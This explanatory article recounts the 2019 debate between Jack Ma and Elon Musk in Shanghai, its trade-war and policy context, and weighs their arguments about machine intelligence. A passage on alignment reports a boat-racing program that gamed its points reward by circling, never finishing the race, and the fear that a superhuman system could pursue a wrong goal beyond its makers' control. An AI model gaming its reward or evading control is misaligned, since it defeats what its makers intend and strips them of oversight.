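# The 2019 debate between Jack Ma and Elon Musk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

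## Why Jack Ma and Elon Musk met on stage in Shanghai

Jack Ma and Elon Musk talked for about 45 minutes on 29 August 2019 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Ma was executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, and Musk was chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. It was their first appearance together. Musk said that artificial intelligence (AI) would far surpass people and could end up controlling them. Ma answered that people could never make anything smarter than themselves and had no reason to be afraid.

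The organisers called the session a dialogue, and their Business Wire release, *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2019 Opened Grandly in Shanghai* (2019), described it as the climax of the opening ceremony. Bloomberg and other news outlets called it a debate, which became the usual name, though nobody set a motion or kept time. The two men had no moderator, according to *Ma vs. Musk* (2019), a report in the telecommunications trade press. *AI face-off* (Dai, 2019) reported that they also answered prepared questions from Chinese internet users.

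### The conference and China's 2030 target

WAIC is a yearly forum and trade fair for officials, companies and researchers, run by the Chinese state. The Pudong government's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference to open in Shanghai* (2019) lists that year's hosts as the national planning commission, the ministries of science and of industry, the office of the central cyberspace commission, the Chinese academies of sciences and of engineering, and the city of Shanghai. President Xi Jinping sent a letter of congratulation to the first conference, in September 2018, and Vice Premier Liu He spoke there, according to *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), a notice from the city's industry commission, SHEITC.

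The Pudong government reported 200,000 visitors at the 2018 conference, but SHINE's *WAIC* (2019), from a Shanghai news site, put the figure at 170,000 and said that the organisers expected 200,000 in 2019. Xu's *Elon Musk, Jack Ma to Hold Dialogue at World AI Conference* (2019) reported that about 300 companies exhibited at the second conference, 50% more than the year before. More than half of the guest speakers at the forums came from abroad.

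The national plan behind the conference was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. It is available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council wanted Chinese AI to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, it wanted some Chinese technologies to lead the world and the core industry to pass 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan. The council acknowledged that China still lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and in high-end chips.

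China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan warned that AI could change the structure of employment, violate privacy, unsettle law and social theory, and cause trouble between countries. It called for development that would stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". Xi Jinping's letter to the 2018 conference raised similar concerns about law, security, employment and ethics. Chinese officials were therefore already discussing the risks of AI when Musk arrived, though these documents mostly covered risks that a ministry could regulate, rather than the machine takeover that worried him.

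At WAIC, officials could show progress towards the 2030 target and recruit help with it. During the 2019 opening they named ten more companies, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the face-recognition firm Megvii, to run "open innovation platforms". Each platform puts a leading company in charge of one field of AI, and that company opens its software, test data and services to smaller firms. The Ministry of Science and Technology approves each platform and can close it, according to the scheme's rules, which Georgetown University's research centre CSET translated as *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction*. The additions brought the number of platforms from five to 15, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance*. Alibaba had been on the list since 2017, for "smart city" technology.

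Shanghai had its own target of building an AI industry worth more than 100 billion yuan by 2020. *Shanghai striving to be nexus of artificial intelligence development* (He and He, 2019) reported that Li Qiang, the city's Communist Party secretary, spoke at the opening about openness and market access, and that Wang Zhijun, a vice-minister of industry, invited multinational companies to set up AI laboratories in China. The hosts wanted foreign companies and famous foreigners, and Musk offered both. The setting also suited an optimist better than someone warning about AI, which matters when comparing what the two speakers said.

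### Ma and Musk that week

Ma had twelve days left as Alibaba's chairman when he met Musk. He had announced his retirement a year ahead, on his 54th birthday, and set it for 10 September 2019, the company's twentieth anniversary (Bach, 2018, *Who Is Alibaba’s New Chairman, Daniel Zhang?*). He was one of the most admired businessmen in China and, according to Bloomberg, the richest. He was also a member of the Communist Party, and the news agency Kazinform, citing Japan's Kyodo News, credited part of Alibaba's success to his good communication with the government. But he did not speak for the government, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January he argued for lighter regulation of technology than Beijing's and complained about the fear of technology he encountered there (Zillman, 2019).

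"I'm not a tech guy," Ma told Musk in his first remarks on stage, according to *Elon Musk and Jack Ma offer the same old, same old*, a Reuters report published by BusinessLIVE. Ma had taught English before he went into business, so this was a fair description of his training, but it understated his position. Alibaba used AI heavily in its shops and increasingly in its cloud-computing business, and it had invested in Megvii and SenseTime, two of the best-known Chinese AI companies.

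When Musk came to Shanghai, he was the best-known businessman in the world warning that AI might be a catastrophe, as he had done publicly since 2014. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, a research laboratory meant to develop AI safely, and he left its board in 2018. He also owned Neuralink, which was developing implants to connect the brain to a computer. He proposed these implants as a way for people to keep up with machines. Tesla was selling a driver-assistance system, Autopilot, that he hoped to turn into full self-driving.

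*Ma vs. Musk* argued that each man's opinion suited his business. This is clearly true of Ma, since Alibaba sold AI and he, its chairman, said that AI was nothing to fear. The argument is weaker for Musk, because people who fear AI might buy brain implants but might also refuse to buy self-driving cars, and he began warning about AI before Neuralink existed.

Musk's more pressing interest in Shanghai was a factory. Tesla had broken ground in January 2019 at Lingang, on the city's south-eastern edge, and the state news agency Xinhua marvelled at how quickly the building had gone up in *Top speed at Tesla Shanghai gigafactory* (2019). Liao (2019) reported in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line* that local inspectors had approved the first phase ten days before the debate, and that Tesla had spent an estimated 16 billion yuan (2.3 billion dollars) on it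 out of a planned total of 50 billion. Tesla meant to start production by the end of the year, at about 3,000 Model 3 cars a week, and eventually to build 500,000 cars a year there.

AFP's *Sidestepping trade war, Musk breaks ground on Tesla Shanghai plant* (2019) explained that China normally required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese firms, and so share their profits and technology. Tesla was the first to benefit from a new policy that let foreign carmakers own their Chinese plants outright. Musk therefore had much to thank his hosts for, and he could still lose a lot because the assembly lines were still being installed.

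### The trade war

The United States and China had been raising tariffs on each other's goods since 2018, and the week before the conference was one of the worst of the dispute. On Friday 23 August, China threatened new tariffs on $75 billion of American goods. President Donald Trump replied that he would raise tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods from 25% to 30%. He also announced on Twitter that American companies were "hereby ordered to immediately start looking for an alternative to China". Fortune (2019) reported that Jennifer Hillman, a Georgetown law professor, said he had no authority to give such an order, but he could make business with China more expensive.

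The trade dispute affected Tesla directly. According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2019), Beijing said it would reinstate a 25% tariff on American cars, which it had lifted earlier that year as a goodwill gesture. A Model 3 built in Shanghai would avoid the tariff, but the larger Model S and Model X would not, because Musk planned to keep making them in the United States for all markets, including China.

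Six days after Trump's order, Musk walked on stage at a Chinese government conference. The day before, Bloomberg's *Musk to join China AI summit despite Trump ordering firms 'out'* (2019) had questioned why he would risk his own government's anger, and gave one possible reason: Tesla earned about 11% of its revenue in China. The focus on AI made his visit more sensitive than cars alone would have. The Trump administration saw China's aim to lead in AI as a military and industrial threat. It had restricted sales of American technology to Huawei and was reportedly considering similar restrictions on Megvii. Bloomberg's report on the debate, *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba’s Jack Ma Sound Grounded*, described Musk's presence as a signal to Washington, because such a prominent American lent credence to China's 2030 target.

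Global Times, a Chinese newspaper close to the Communist Party, reported a similar view in *China presents leading AI achievements at WAIC 2019* (2019). The industry analyst Xiang Ligang said that Musk's visit reflected both a split between American companies and their government and the appeal of the Chinese market.

It is unclear how much of this Musk intended. Zhang Hongtao, one of the organisers, told Bloomberg that they had secured his attendance "quite early", which suggests that he accepted before Trump's order and then did not cancel. Executives from other American companies, including Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Qualcomm, also attended, and IBM was among the companies due to sign agreements during the conference. Musk's visit is good evidence that he would not give up China to please Trump, but very weak evidence of what he thought about Chinese AI policy.

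When the organisers announced the session, there was much speculation that Ma and Musk would discuss the trade war, the Tesla factory or Ma's retirement, according to the Reuters report. Zhang had said that Musk would tell delegates more about the Shanghai investment. Musk had tweeted that he would launch a Chinese branch of The Boring Company, his tunnelling firm, at WAIC.

The launch did not happen, and Reuters reported that the two men avoided all mention of the trade war, the factory and the retirement. Global Times, however, reported that Musk said during the talk that he was impressed with progress at the factory, and that he called China "the future". Neither outlet reported either man saying anything about tariffs, though both men had commented on the trade dispute before. Musk's factory was half built and Ma was twelve days from retirement, so both had reasons to be tactful, and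 the future of machine intelligence was a safer subject.

### What "AI" meant in August 2019

Artificial intelligence is a loose term for software that does things people do with their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing a move in chess. A chess program does only one of these things. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would be an AI that could do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. A *superintelligence* would be far more capable than the best people at nearly all of them. Nobody had built either in 2019, and researchers disagreed about whether anyone would within decades or at all.

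People who worry about superintelligence often speak of *existential risk*, a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. If AI took half the jobs in a country, the result might be a disaster, but it wouldn't be an existential one, because people could recover from it. The worry rests largely on the problem of *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. This is hard because programmers usually have to train a system on something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race. People who worry about superintelligence fear that a system much cleverer than its makers might pursue a wrong goal just as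 single-mindedly, and that its makers would be unable to stop it.

The AI on show in Shanghai was far from that. Visitors could see a self-driving road-sweeper, a booth for remote medical consultations, and an autonomous lorry without a cab, for which the maker had seven orders.

The most striking AI results of the time came from games. Boreham and Ding reported in *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* that Musk cited Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero on stage. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. A year later DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. But DeepMind had to train it separately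 for each game, and it could do nothing outside those games.

Language was the other important field in AI, though few people outside research were following it. In February 2019 OpenAI had presented GPT-2, a program that could continue a given text with several paragraphs of fluent English, but often drifted off topic or contradicted itself. OpenAI withheld the largest version because it was worried about misuse, and still had not released it when Ma and Musk met.

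Most companies used little or no AI. According to an account from his firm, Sinovation Ventures (2019), Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and one of China's leading technology investors, told the conference that AI had reached only about 4% of its possible users, and he compared the moment to the internet's yellow pages era. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all the recent progress, trains large networks of simple computing units on data. Lee thought it had matured. He said industry could still do a great deal with it, but researchers needed to invent new techniques to replace it, and no one could predict when such inventions would come.

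## What the two men said, according to the transcripts

The fullest record of the conversation is the transcript that Boreham and Ding published with the video on the Shanghai news site SHINE. It runs from the opening joke to the last words, so it shows who raised each topic and in what order. The transcription is rough, with Neuralink spelled "Neurolink" throughout and a few sentences that make no sense. But Reuters' *Tesla's Musk and Alibaba's Ma meet for the first time in Shanghai* (2019), the agency's log of its own footage, quotes a passage from each man, and both match the SHINE text almost exactly.

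Two shorter versions help where the full text is garbled. *Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai* (He and He, 2019), published in the newspaper China Daily, condenses the talk under five headings. *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), published in China by Caixin Global, contains the exchanges Bloomberg found memorable, lightly edited. Both versions group the remarks by theme, so a reader can't always tell what a speaker was responding to.

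Most outlets said the debate lasted 45 minutes. Reuters said "over half an hour" in a report carried by BusinessLIVE, and the news agency AFP said an hour in a report that The News International published as *Jack Ma vs Elon Musk*. Market Realist's *Elon Musk or Jack Ma* (2019) dated the debate to a Wednesday. It took place on a Thursday morning in Shanghai, which was Wednesday evening in New York.

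### Who chose the subjects

The two men spoke without a moderator. They had a range of set topics and prepared questions from Chinese internet users, according to BBC's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma disagree about AI's threat*. ITPro's *Ma and Musk trade clashing view in AI threat* reported that they took no questions from the host or the audience. Both accounts can be true if the organisers collected the questions beforehand and left the speakers to deal with them.

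Ma announced almost every change of subject, and several of his questions sound as if he was reading them out. He asked what new jobs AI would create, "or has the change already started?", and later whether Musk had any advice for young professionals who wanted a career in AI. He answered both questions himself, at length, before Musk spoke. Ma acted as both host and opponent, and twice he changed the subject just after Musk had said something alarming.

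### From "Alibaba Intelligence" to the boot loader

Musk began by saying he had heard that AI meant love, a pun on *ai*, the Chinese word for love. Ma replied that he hated the term "artificial intelligence" and called it "Alibaba Intelligence". Musk said that this might end up being true.

Musk said people underestimate AI because they picture a smart human. He expected it to be much smarter than the smartest human, and he compared people to chimpanzees, which can't really understand humans and mostly care about other chimpanzees. He would be amazed if the gap between AI and humans were only as large as the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He thought AI researchers mistakenly assumed that they were intelligent, so many of them could not imagine anything smarter than themselves. He was not sure what to do about such machines, but said, "I hope they're nice."

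Musk offered Neuralink as a partial answer. He argued that people were already cyborgs, since losing a phone felt like losing a limb, but that the connection between person and machine was far too slow. It was slowest from person to machine, and had become slower still when people went from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs. He put human output at a few hundred bits per second, or generously a few thousand, against a trillion for a computer, which would make the computer roughly a billion times faster. He said that human speech would sound something like whale song to a computer, and that the computer would grow impatient, as if it were "talking to a tree". An implant would speed up the connection and let people "go along for the ride".

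Ma did not respond to any of this. He said he was "all about life" and that AI interested him because it would help people understand themselves after two centuries of studying the outside world. He also said that 99.99% of the predictions people had ever made were wrong. Musk asked, "Including that one?" Ma cheerfully agreed, and Musk added that 80% of statistics were false. Nobody laughed, so Musk had to tell the audience that it was a joke.

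Ma said people who feared AI had "college smartness". "People like us, street smart, we're never scared of that," he said. He added that street-smart people thought AI was great fun and wanted to change themselves to embrace it.

Ma was dividing people by how they had learned what they knew, not by country. In the text that Boreham and Ding published, he never calls the fear of AI Western or American, or claims that Chinese people are free of it. China Daily's version, Bloomberg's excerpts and the BBC's long quotations contain no such remark either. The word "us" is also hard to read as "us Chinese", because he was talking to Musk. The BBC took it to mean both men on the stage, while GeekWire and ITPro took it to mean people like Ma. If the BBC was right, Ma was including Musk among those who do not fear AI, a few minutes after Musk had said he hoped the machines would be nice.

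Some accounts leave out the contrast. The excerpts in Caixin Global replace the words "college smartness" with an ellipsis. Dai quoted Ma as describing people who are "street-smart about AI", which sounds like people who know the technology well. Ma had just said that he was not a tech guy, and he meant nearly the opposite.

"I dunno man, it's like famous last words," Musk answered. He pointed to how fast video games had improved. About 50 years earlier the most advanced was Pong, in which two rectangles knock a square back and forth. Now millions of people could play together in photorealistic simulations. (Bloomberg's excerpts have "40 realistic", an obvious mishearing.) At any rate of improvement, he said, games would become indistinguishable from reality, unless civilisation ended first. Even if progress slowed a thousandfold, the wait would be tiny compared with the 13.8 billion years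 the universe has existed.

The texts contradict each other here on whether Musk called himself optimistic. In the full text, he says he is not preaching doom and gloom and calls himself "a naturally optimistic person", while He and He printed "not a naturally optimistic person". The full text is almost certainly right. In it, Musk begins a sentence with "I'm not trying to be", drops it, and starts again with "I'm a naturally optimistic person". Someone condensing the talk could easily have joined the two.

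He still ended on a bleak image. Humanity, he said, might be a biological boot loader for a superintelligence, since silicon circuits could not evolve by themselves and biology had to come first. A boot loader is the small piece of code that a computer needs in order to start. The SHINE text has "biological super-intelligence", which loses the contrast between biology and machines, and the BBC has "digital". The BBC must be right, because Musk had used the same line on Twitter in August 2014, and Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes that tweet with "digital superintelligence". But the BBC changed the order of his remarks. It presented Neuralink as Musk's way of avoiding the boot loader's fate, whereas he had recommended the implants several minutes earlier, as a way to overcome human slowness.

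"Good," said Ma. "Well let's talk about something fun."

### Mars, jobs and schools

Ma joked that he had just come back from Mars and was more interested in Earth, and he asked why Musk was so curious about Mars. Musk answered that people should do whatever made it most likely that consciousness would continue. He cited the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of aliens in such an old and large universe, as a reason not to count on consciousness surviving. He said that life could spread to another planet for the first time in Earth's 4.5 billion years. Since nobody knew how long that would remain possible, he thought it wise to assume that the time was short.

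Much of their disagreement came from how far ahead each man looked. Musk thought in billions of years, while Ma said that each person had about a hundred. Ma thought it was very difficult to secure the future of the Earth, but that people could secure the next hundred years. He said that sending a million people to Mars was great, but 7.4 billion would still be living on Earth. He admired Musk as a hero and wanted more heroes "working hard on the Earth". He also said that a person could get to Mars quite easily by stepping off a tall building. "Yeah, that's not how it works, though," said Musk, who then insisted that he was very pro-Earth. He wanted to spend no more than about 1% of Earth's resources on other planets, which he placed somewhere between what people spent on lipstick and what they spent on health care.

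In the full text, Musk denies that he sees Mars as just an escape hatch or thinks the Earth is doomed. The dangers he names are an outside force and an "internal unforced error", and he doesn't mention robots. *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Debate on Humanity's Future Amid Robots* (Wang, 2019), published on the Chinese business site Yicai Global, wrongly describes Mars as Musk's exit plan in case robots plotted to take over. The mistake is understandable, since the boot loader had come up a moment before.

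Musk finished the subject by praising China for the speed of work on Tesla's factory and for its rocket start-ups, two of which he believed had reached orbit. Ma mentioned the factory too, in his last speech, so it did come up, as Global Times reported and contrary to Reuters.

Ma asked for another topic and chose jobs. He said people had feared for their jobs in every technological revolution of the past 200 years, and each had created more jobs. He also asked why people should want so many. Electricity had given people free evenings for karaoke and dancing, he said, and AI would give them more time for "enjoying being human beings". He thought people should work "three days a week, four hours a day". His grandfather had visited three cities, his father 30 and he about 300, and he said his grandchildren would probably visit 3,000. He predicted that people would live to 120 and have fewer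 children, so there would be work that nobody wanted to do, such as looking after the very old. He said AI would do that work.

Ma's comments about a 12-hour work week surprised people who knew his record. Bloomberg pointed out that only months earlier he had called it a privilege to work "996", meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

Musk thought that AI would make jobs "kind of pointless". He said the last job left would probably be writing AI software, until the AI wrote its own. Until then, he recommended engineering and physics, art, or anything in which people wanted to deal with other people. The BBC concluded that he saw mass unemployment as a real concern, but he never mentions unemployment or lost income in the full text. He worried that people would fall behind the machines, and said they had to work out "this Neurolink situation" quickly because "we don't have much time".

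Ma asked, "We don't have much time of what?" Musk repeated that he meant Neuralink, then compared awareness of technology to a mostly flat city with a few very tall spires, where anyone not at the top of a spire couldn't see the shape of the whole city. Ma answered that he never worried about things he couldn't solve. He let other people solve them, and if nobody could, he let them be. He then changed the subject to education.

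Discussing education, Ma said, "I'm sure the machine will be much more clever than human beings," a concession that most reports overlooked. He argued that computers already remembered and calculated better than people, so it made little sense for schools to keep training children to do those things for an industrial economy. He wanted schools to teach painting, singing and dancing, and to make children more creative. He considered a computer only a toy, and said, "Man cannot even make a mosquito." He believed that wisdom came from the heart, which people had, while computers had chips.

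Ma expected machines to beat humans at everything he called clever, but he thought they would never have wisdom or smartness, which he treated as a different quality. CGTN (2019), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reported a broader claim, that computers could never surpass human intelligence.

Musk judged education by whether it helped a person predict the future with less error. He said he wasn't sure that 99.9% of predictions were wrong, as Ma had claimed, but that people were generally not very good at predicting and often didn't try. He called lectures "the worst". He said that although helicopters would fly themselves by then, a person with Neuralink might one day upload the skill of flying one, as characters do in the film *The Matrix*.

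### The challenge to name something smarter

The sharpest exchange of the morning began unprompted, while Ma was still talking about education. He said that the disasters people expected from AI were really human mistakes, and that people learn from mistakes and correct them. He called the human brain the best resource on Earth and said machines should always remain its toys and tools. For two years, he said, he had listened to people say that machines would control human beings. "I think it's impossible," he said. He added that, according to "the science", which he did not specify, people could never create another animal smarter than themselves.

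"Animal" is an odd word for a computer, but it also appears in He and He, so Ma almost certainly said it. Bloomberg's excerpts have "another thing", which makes the claim look aimed squarely at machines. The difference doesn't matter much, because Ma plainly meant to include computers. A moment later he challenged Musk to name "animals or things" made by humans that were smarter than people.

Musk replied that he very much disagreed. "Okay. That's good," said Ma. In Bloomberg's report, Musk laughs and disagrees directly after Ma's words about control, so he seems to be predicting a takeover. In the full text, Ma's claim about creating something smarter comes in between, and Musk argued only against that claim. He may well have rejected both, but he did not describe at any point in the debate how machines might take control of people. He said that people would be too slow, that they would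 be left behind, and that AI would far surpass them.

Musk continued that the first thing to assume was that people were dumb. The transcripts differ on the wording: the SHINE text has "bred out", He and He have "very down", and Market Realist has "very dumb", the only version that makes sense. Musk said that early humans had run around trying not to be eaten, and now people had heating and farms. Things had become much smarter and would continue to do so, because "we are not the last step in evolution".

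Ma then asked Musk for his example, and Musk named computers. He said people had treated chess as proof of a smart human until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that a mobile phone could now beat the world champion. Computers had since won at Go too, and he compared playing Go against one to fighting Zeus. He said people kept changing the standard for intelligence, while the range of intellectual pursuits in which humans were still better shrank every year. Machines would soon surpass humans in every way, "guaranteed", he said, unless civilisation ended first.

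Ma did not dispute these results. He said that computers might be clever but that human beings were much smarter. Musk said, "Yeah, definitely not." Ma explained that cleverness was academic and came from knowledge, while smartness came from experience. This is close to the contrast he had drawn earlier between college and the street. Together, the two contrasts imply that people who worried about AI had much the same kind of intelligence as computers.

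Ma also said that people had invented the computer, and that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. He called it stupid to compete with a machine at what it did best. Nobody raced against cars on foot, he said, and people had designed chess and Go to play against each other. He had never played either game against a computer, though he would be happy to watch two computers fight it out.

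Musk in turn challenged Ma to name something that people did better than a computer, so that they could "see if that happens". Ma replied that the computer was only one of the clever tools people had made, and that they would make much cleverer ones. This did not answer the challenge, and if anything it supported Musk's argument.

Instead of pressing Ma, Musk explained that he measured AI's progress by the "degrees of freedom" in the problems it could solve, meaning roughly how many different ways a situation can develop. He said that checkers has few, and that ordinary software had solved it completely. Chess has many orders of magnitude more, Go many more than chess, and reality the most. According to Musk, AI was moving towards reality step by step until it could completely simulate a person, or many people at once.

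### Population, love and death

Musk went from that thought to the idea that everyone might already be living in a simulation. He joked that life was a video game with incredible graphics, a confusing plot, and a respawn time, the wait before a player gets a new life, of 20 years. He connected the 20 years it takes to raise a person to the birth rate, which Ma had brought up earlier. If the future with AI was benevolent, he said, the world's biggest problem in 20 years would be "population collapse".

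Ma agreed completely with Musk about population decline. He said that China's 1.4 billion people sounded like a lot, but he expected the decline to speed up and cause the country big trouble within 20 years. Musk said that people usually suggested immigration as a solution, and asked where the immigrants would come from. Ma suggested that Musk wanted them on Mars, and Musk replied that Mars did need people, because it had only robots.

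The birth figures in the SHINE text are wrong. Ma first says China has "1,800 new babies" a year and later says 80 million. He probably meant 18 million both times. Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of ten thousand, and 1,800 of those make 18 million, while "eighteen" is easy to mishear as "eighty". Eighteen million is also a little over 1% of the population, and Ma himself mentioned 1%.

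The BBC called population the one topic on which the men agreed, and Bloomberg called it just about the only one. CGTN added a second, that better AI would make jobs less important, and GeekWire a third, that the future is hard to predict. Both men expected less need for human work, but they disagreed about what that meant. Ma thought it would give people more free time, while Musk saw it as another reason to develop Neuralink quickly.

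Ma then gave an example of something people did better than a computer, which Musk had asked for several minutes earlier and Ma had failed to provide. He was discussing another subject by then and didn't mention the question. He said machines would do better at things with order and logic, and people at things without them, such as love, for which there is normally no reason. Hatred and crime do have reasons, he said, so Ant Financial, Alibaba's payments affiliate, could teach its machines everything that "bad guys" might try and use the machines to catch them. Musk had said he would test Ma's example, but he didn't. He repeated his opening pun, that AI means love. Ma, delighted, said that anyone who wanted to survive in the future would need a high "LQ", or love quotient, in addition to IQ and EQ, the older measures of intelligence and emotional skill. Musk said that love was the answer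 in many songs.

An announcer broke in to say they had five minutes left and time for one question. Ma let Musk choose, and suggested cars or autonomy. Musk said it felt like picking a path in a video game, then answered, "I choose life."

Ma asked how much longer people could live with the help of AI, and whether AI could help the environment. Musk said that people, rather than AI, could and would solve the environmental problem if they acted at once, and that China was leading the way. On ageing, he imagined that people with a Neuralink implant could save their state and restore it, like a saved game. He said that extending life biologically would be harder because DNA limits lifespan, and a fruit fly that did yoga every day would still die within about four weeks. He doubted that people would be comfortable changing their DNA to live longer, and wasn't sure that anyone should try. He cited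 the saying that old physicists never change their minds but only die, and said it was probably good that everyone died eventually.

Ma's last speech was longer than Musk's. He said that AI could help people live longer and healthier lives, though not necessarily happier ones, and could help them clear rubbish from the oceans, which he thought was harder than going to Mars. He said that he loved Tesla's cars and was glad to have the factory in China, and he asked the audience to trust young people with future problems. He also said, "It's great that human beings make mistakes," and shortly afterwards, "it's great to die."

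According to AFP's report in The News International, Musk answered, "That's probably true." In the SHINE text, his only reply is "Fight for the light of consciousness."

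## Whether their arguments about machine intelligence hold up

Ma's boldest argument has two premises: people make computers, and a maker can't produce something smarter than itself. If both are true, no computer will ever be smarter than people.

Nobody disputes the first premise. Ma attributed the second to "the science", but no science has established such a law, and evolution is a counterexample because natural selection has no intelligence and yet produced human beings. Musk came close to this reply when he said that people were not the last step in evolution. Parents also have children cleverer than themselves, although Ma could fairly answer that parents don't design their children.

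Ma added, correctly, that people couldn't even make a mosquito, which shows how little biologists can build from scratch. But engineers built aircraft that fly faster than any bird without knowing how to make a bird. Musk's argument likewise required only that machines outdo people at thinking, even by different means.

A better version of Ma's argument dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She said that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, any cleverness in a computer comes from its programmer. This was a reasonable description of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, though Musk's word "crushed" was too strong for that score. Chess programs of that type score positions by features that human grandmasters worked out, then search a vast tree of possible moves (Silver, Hubert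 and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

### What DeepMind put into AlphaGo Zero

Lovelace's description fits AlphaGo Zero badly. DeepMind presented this Go program in October 2017, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how they trained it. They gave it the rules but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. For each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search used those estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the search's moves and its forecasts came closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the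 cycle repeated.

DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol four games to one, for several months. AlphaGo Zero was stronger after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

During training, AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer new ones that no professional had known. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) described these as advanced strategies that players had missed in thousands of years of Go. DeepMind's staff could not have put them in by hand. Fan Hui, the European champion who co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper, had already lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo.

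Musk told Ma on stage that AlphaZero had crushed AlphaGo by 100 to 0, but that score belonged to AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), reported it correctly, as did *AlphaGo Zero Beats Its Forerunner in 100 Bouts of Go* (Liao, 2017) in the Chinese business press. AlphaZero, the later program, beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40 in a 100-game Go match. The mistake doesn't damage Musk's argument, but he didn't mention that AlphaGo Zero had learned without human examples, which answers Ma much better than the score does.

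Part of Ma's argument holds up. People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and the definition of winning, and anyone can count who has won at the end of a game. Nobody knows how to score whether a decision was wise or a friendship was worth keeping, and perhaps people can't train a machine to excel at something they can't score. Silver and Hassabis were careful on this point, and hoped to apply similar methods to "other structured problems" such as protein folding and energy use. The lack of a score is a good reason to expect some abilities to come late or with great difficulty. It doesn't make them impossible, because natural selection produced human minds with no better score than survival and reproduction.

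### Clever, smart and faster than a runner

Ma's second defence was that computers are clever, which takes knowledge, but not smart, which takes experience. By those definitions AlphaGo Zero was smart, because it learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. DeepMind also ran an experiment that comes close to testing Ma's distinction. The researchers trained a second network, with the same design, to predict the moves of human experts, which is the academic, knowledge-driven kind of learning that Ma associated with being clever. The second network predicted expert moves better, but the self-taught program still beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

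Ma also thought that learning from mistakes was a human strength, but AlphaGo Zero's training consisted largely of correcting errors. The training procedure tries to minimize a quantity that includes (z − v)², where v is the network's forecast of the game's result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network forecasts a near-certain win and then loses, this term is large, and so is the correction.

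Ma probably meant more by experience than this. He talked about love, death and the heart, and he may have meant the experience of someone who has a body and other people to care about. A Go program has none of that, and perhaps no computer ever will. But Musk was talking about what machines can do. A machine could be better than people at research, business or war without feeling anything, so even if Ma's distinction is true, it doesn't refute Musk's prediction.

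Ma's comparison between playing Go against a computer and racing a car on foot has a similar problem. It is sensible as advice about games, since people still run races a century after the car arrived and still play chess against each other more than 20 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

With his running example, however, Ma conceded most of Musk's point, because people had built a machine that far surpasses them at the task it was built for. Ma needed to explain why this could happen with running but never with thinking, and the only reason he gave was his rule that people cannot make something smarter than themselves.

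Ma compared people to runners, who lost nothing when cars arrived. But cars need someone to decide where they go, and Musk was describing machines that would be better than people at deciding, which leaves open whether people would stay in control. Horses lost their work to cars, so they are a less reassuring comparison. The economist Wassily Leontief made that comparison in the 1980s, when he wrote about what machines might do to human labour.

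### Ma on predictions and mistakes

Ma said that 99.99% of predictions have been wrong and that the few that come true do so by accident. This looks like a general defence against anyone who warns about the future. By this reasoning, the prediction that machines will surpass people will probably fail because most predictions do.

He plainly made the figure up, but forecasts about AI did have a poor record. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. That record was a reason to doubt Musk when he said "guaranteed" in 2019.

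But Ma made predictions too. Saying it is "impossible" for machines to surpass people is one of the strongest predictions he could make, because it covers every future year. He was also "100% sure" that people would live longer. If the 99.99% rule applies to Musk's predictions, it applies to Ma's. Yet their predictions about machines can't both be wrong, because machines will either surpass people at some point or never do so. The rule works for detailed forecasts, which can go wrong in many ways. Simon, for example, was right about the event but badly wrong about the date.

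Even if nobody can predict anything about AI, that doesn't justify Ma's calm. Someone who has no idea what a machine will do can't rule out that it will do harm. Ignorance is at least as good a reason for caution as for confidence, particularly when the possible loss is very large.

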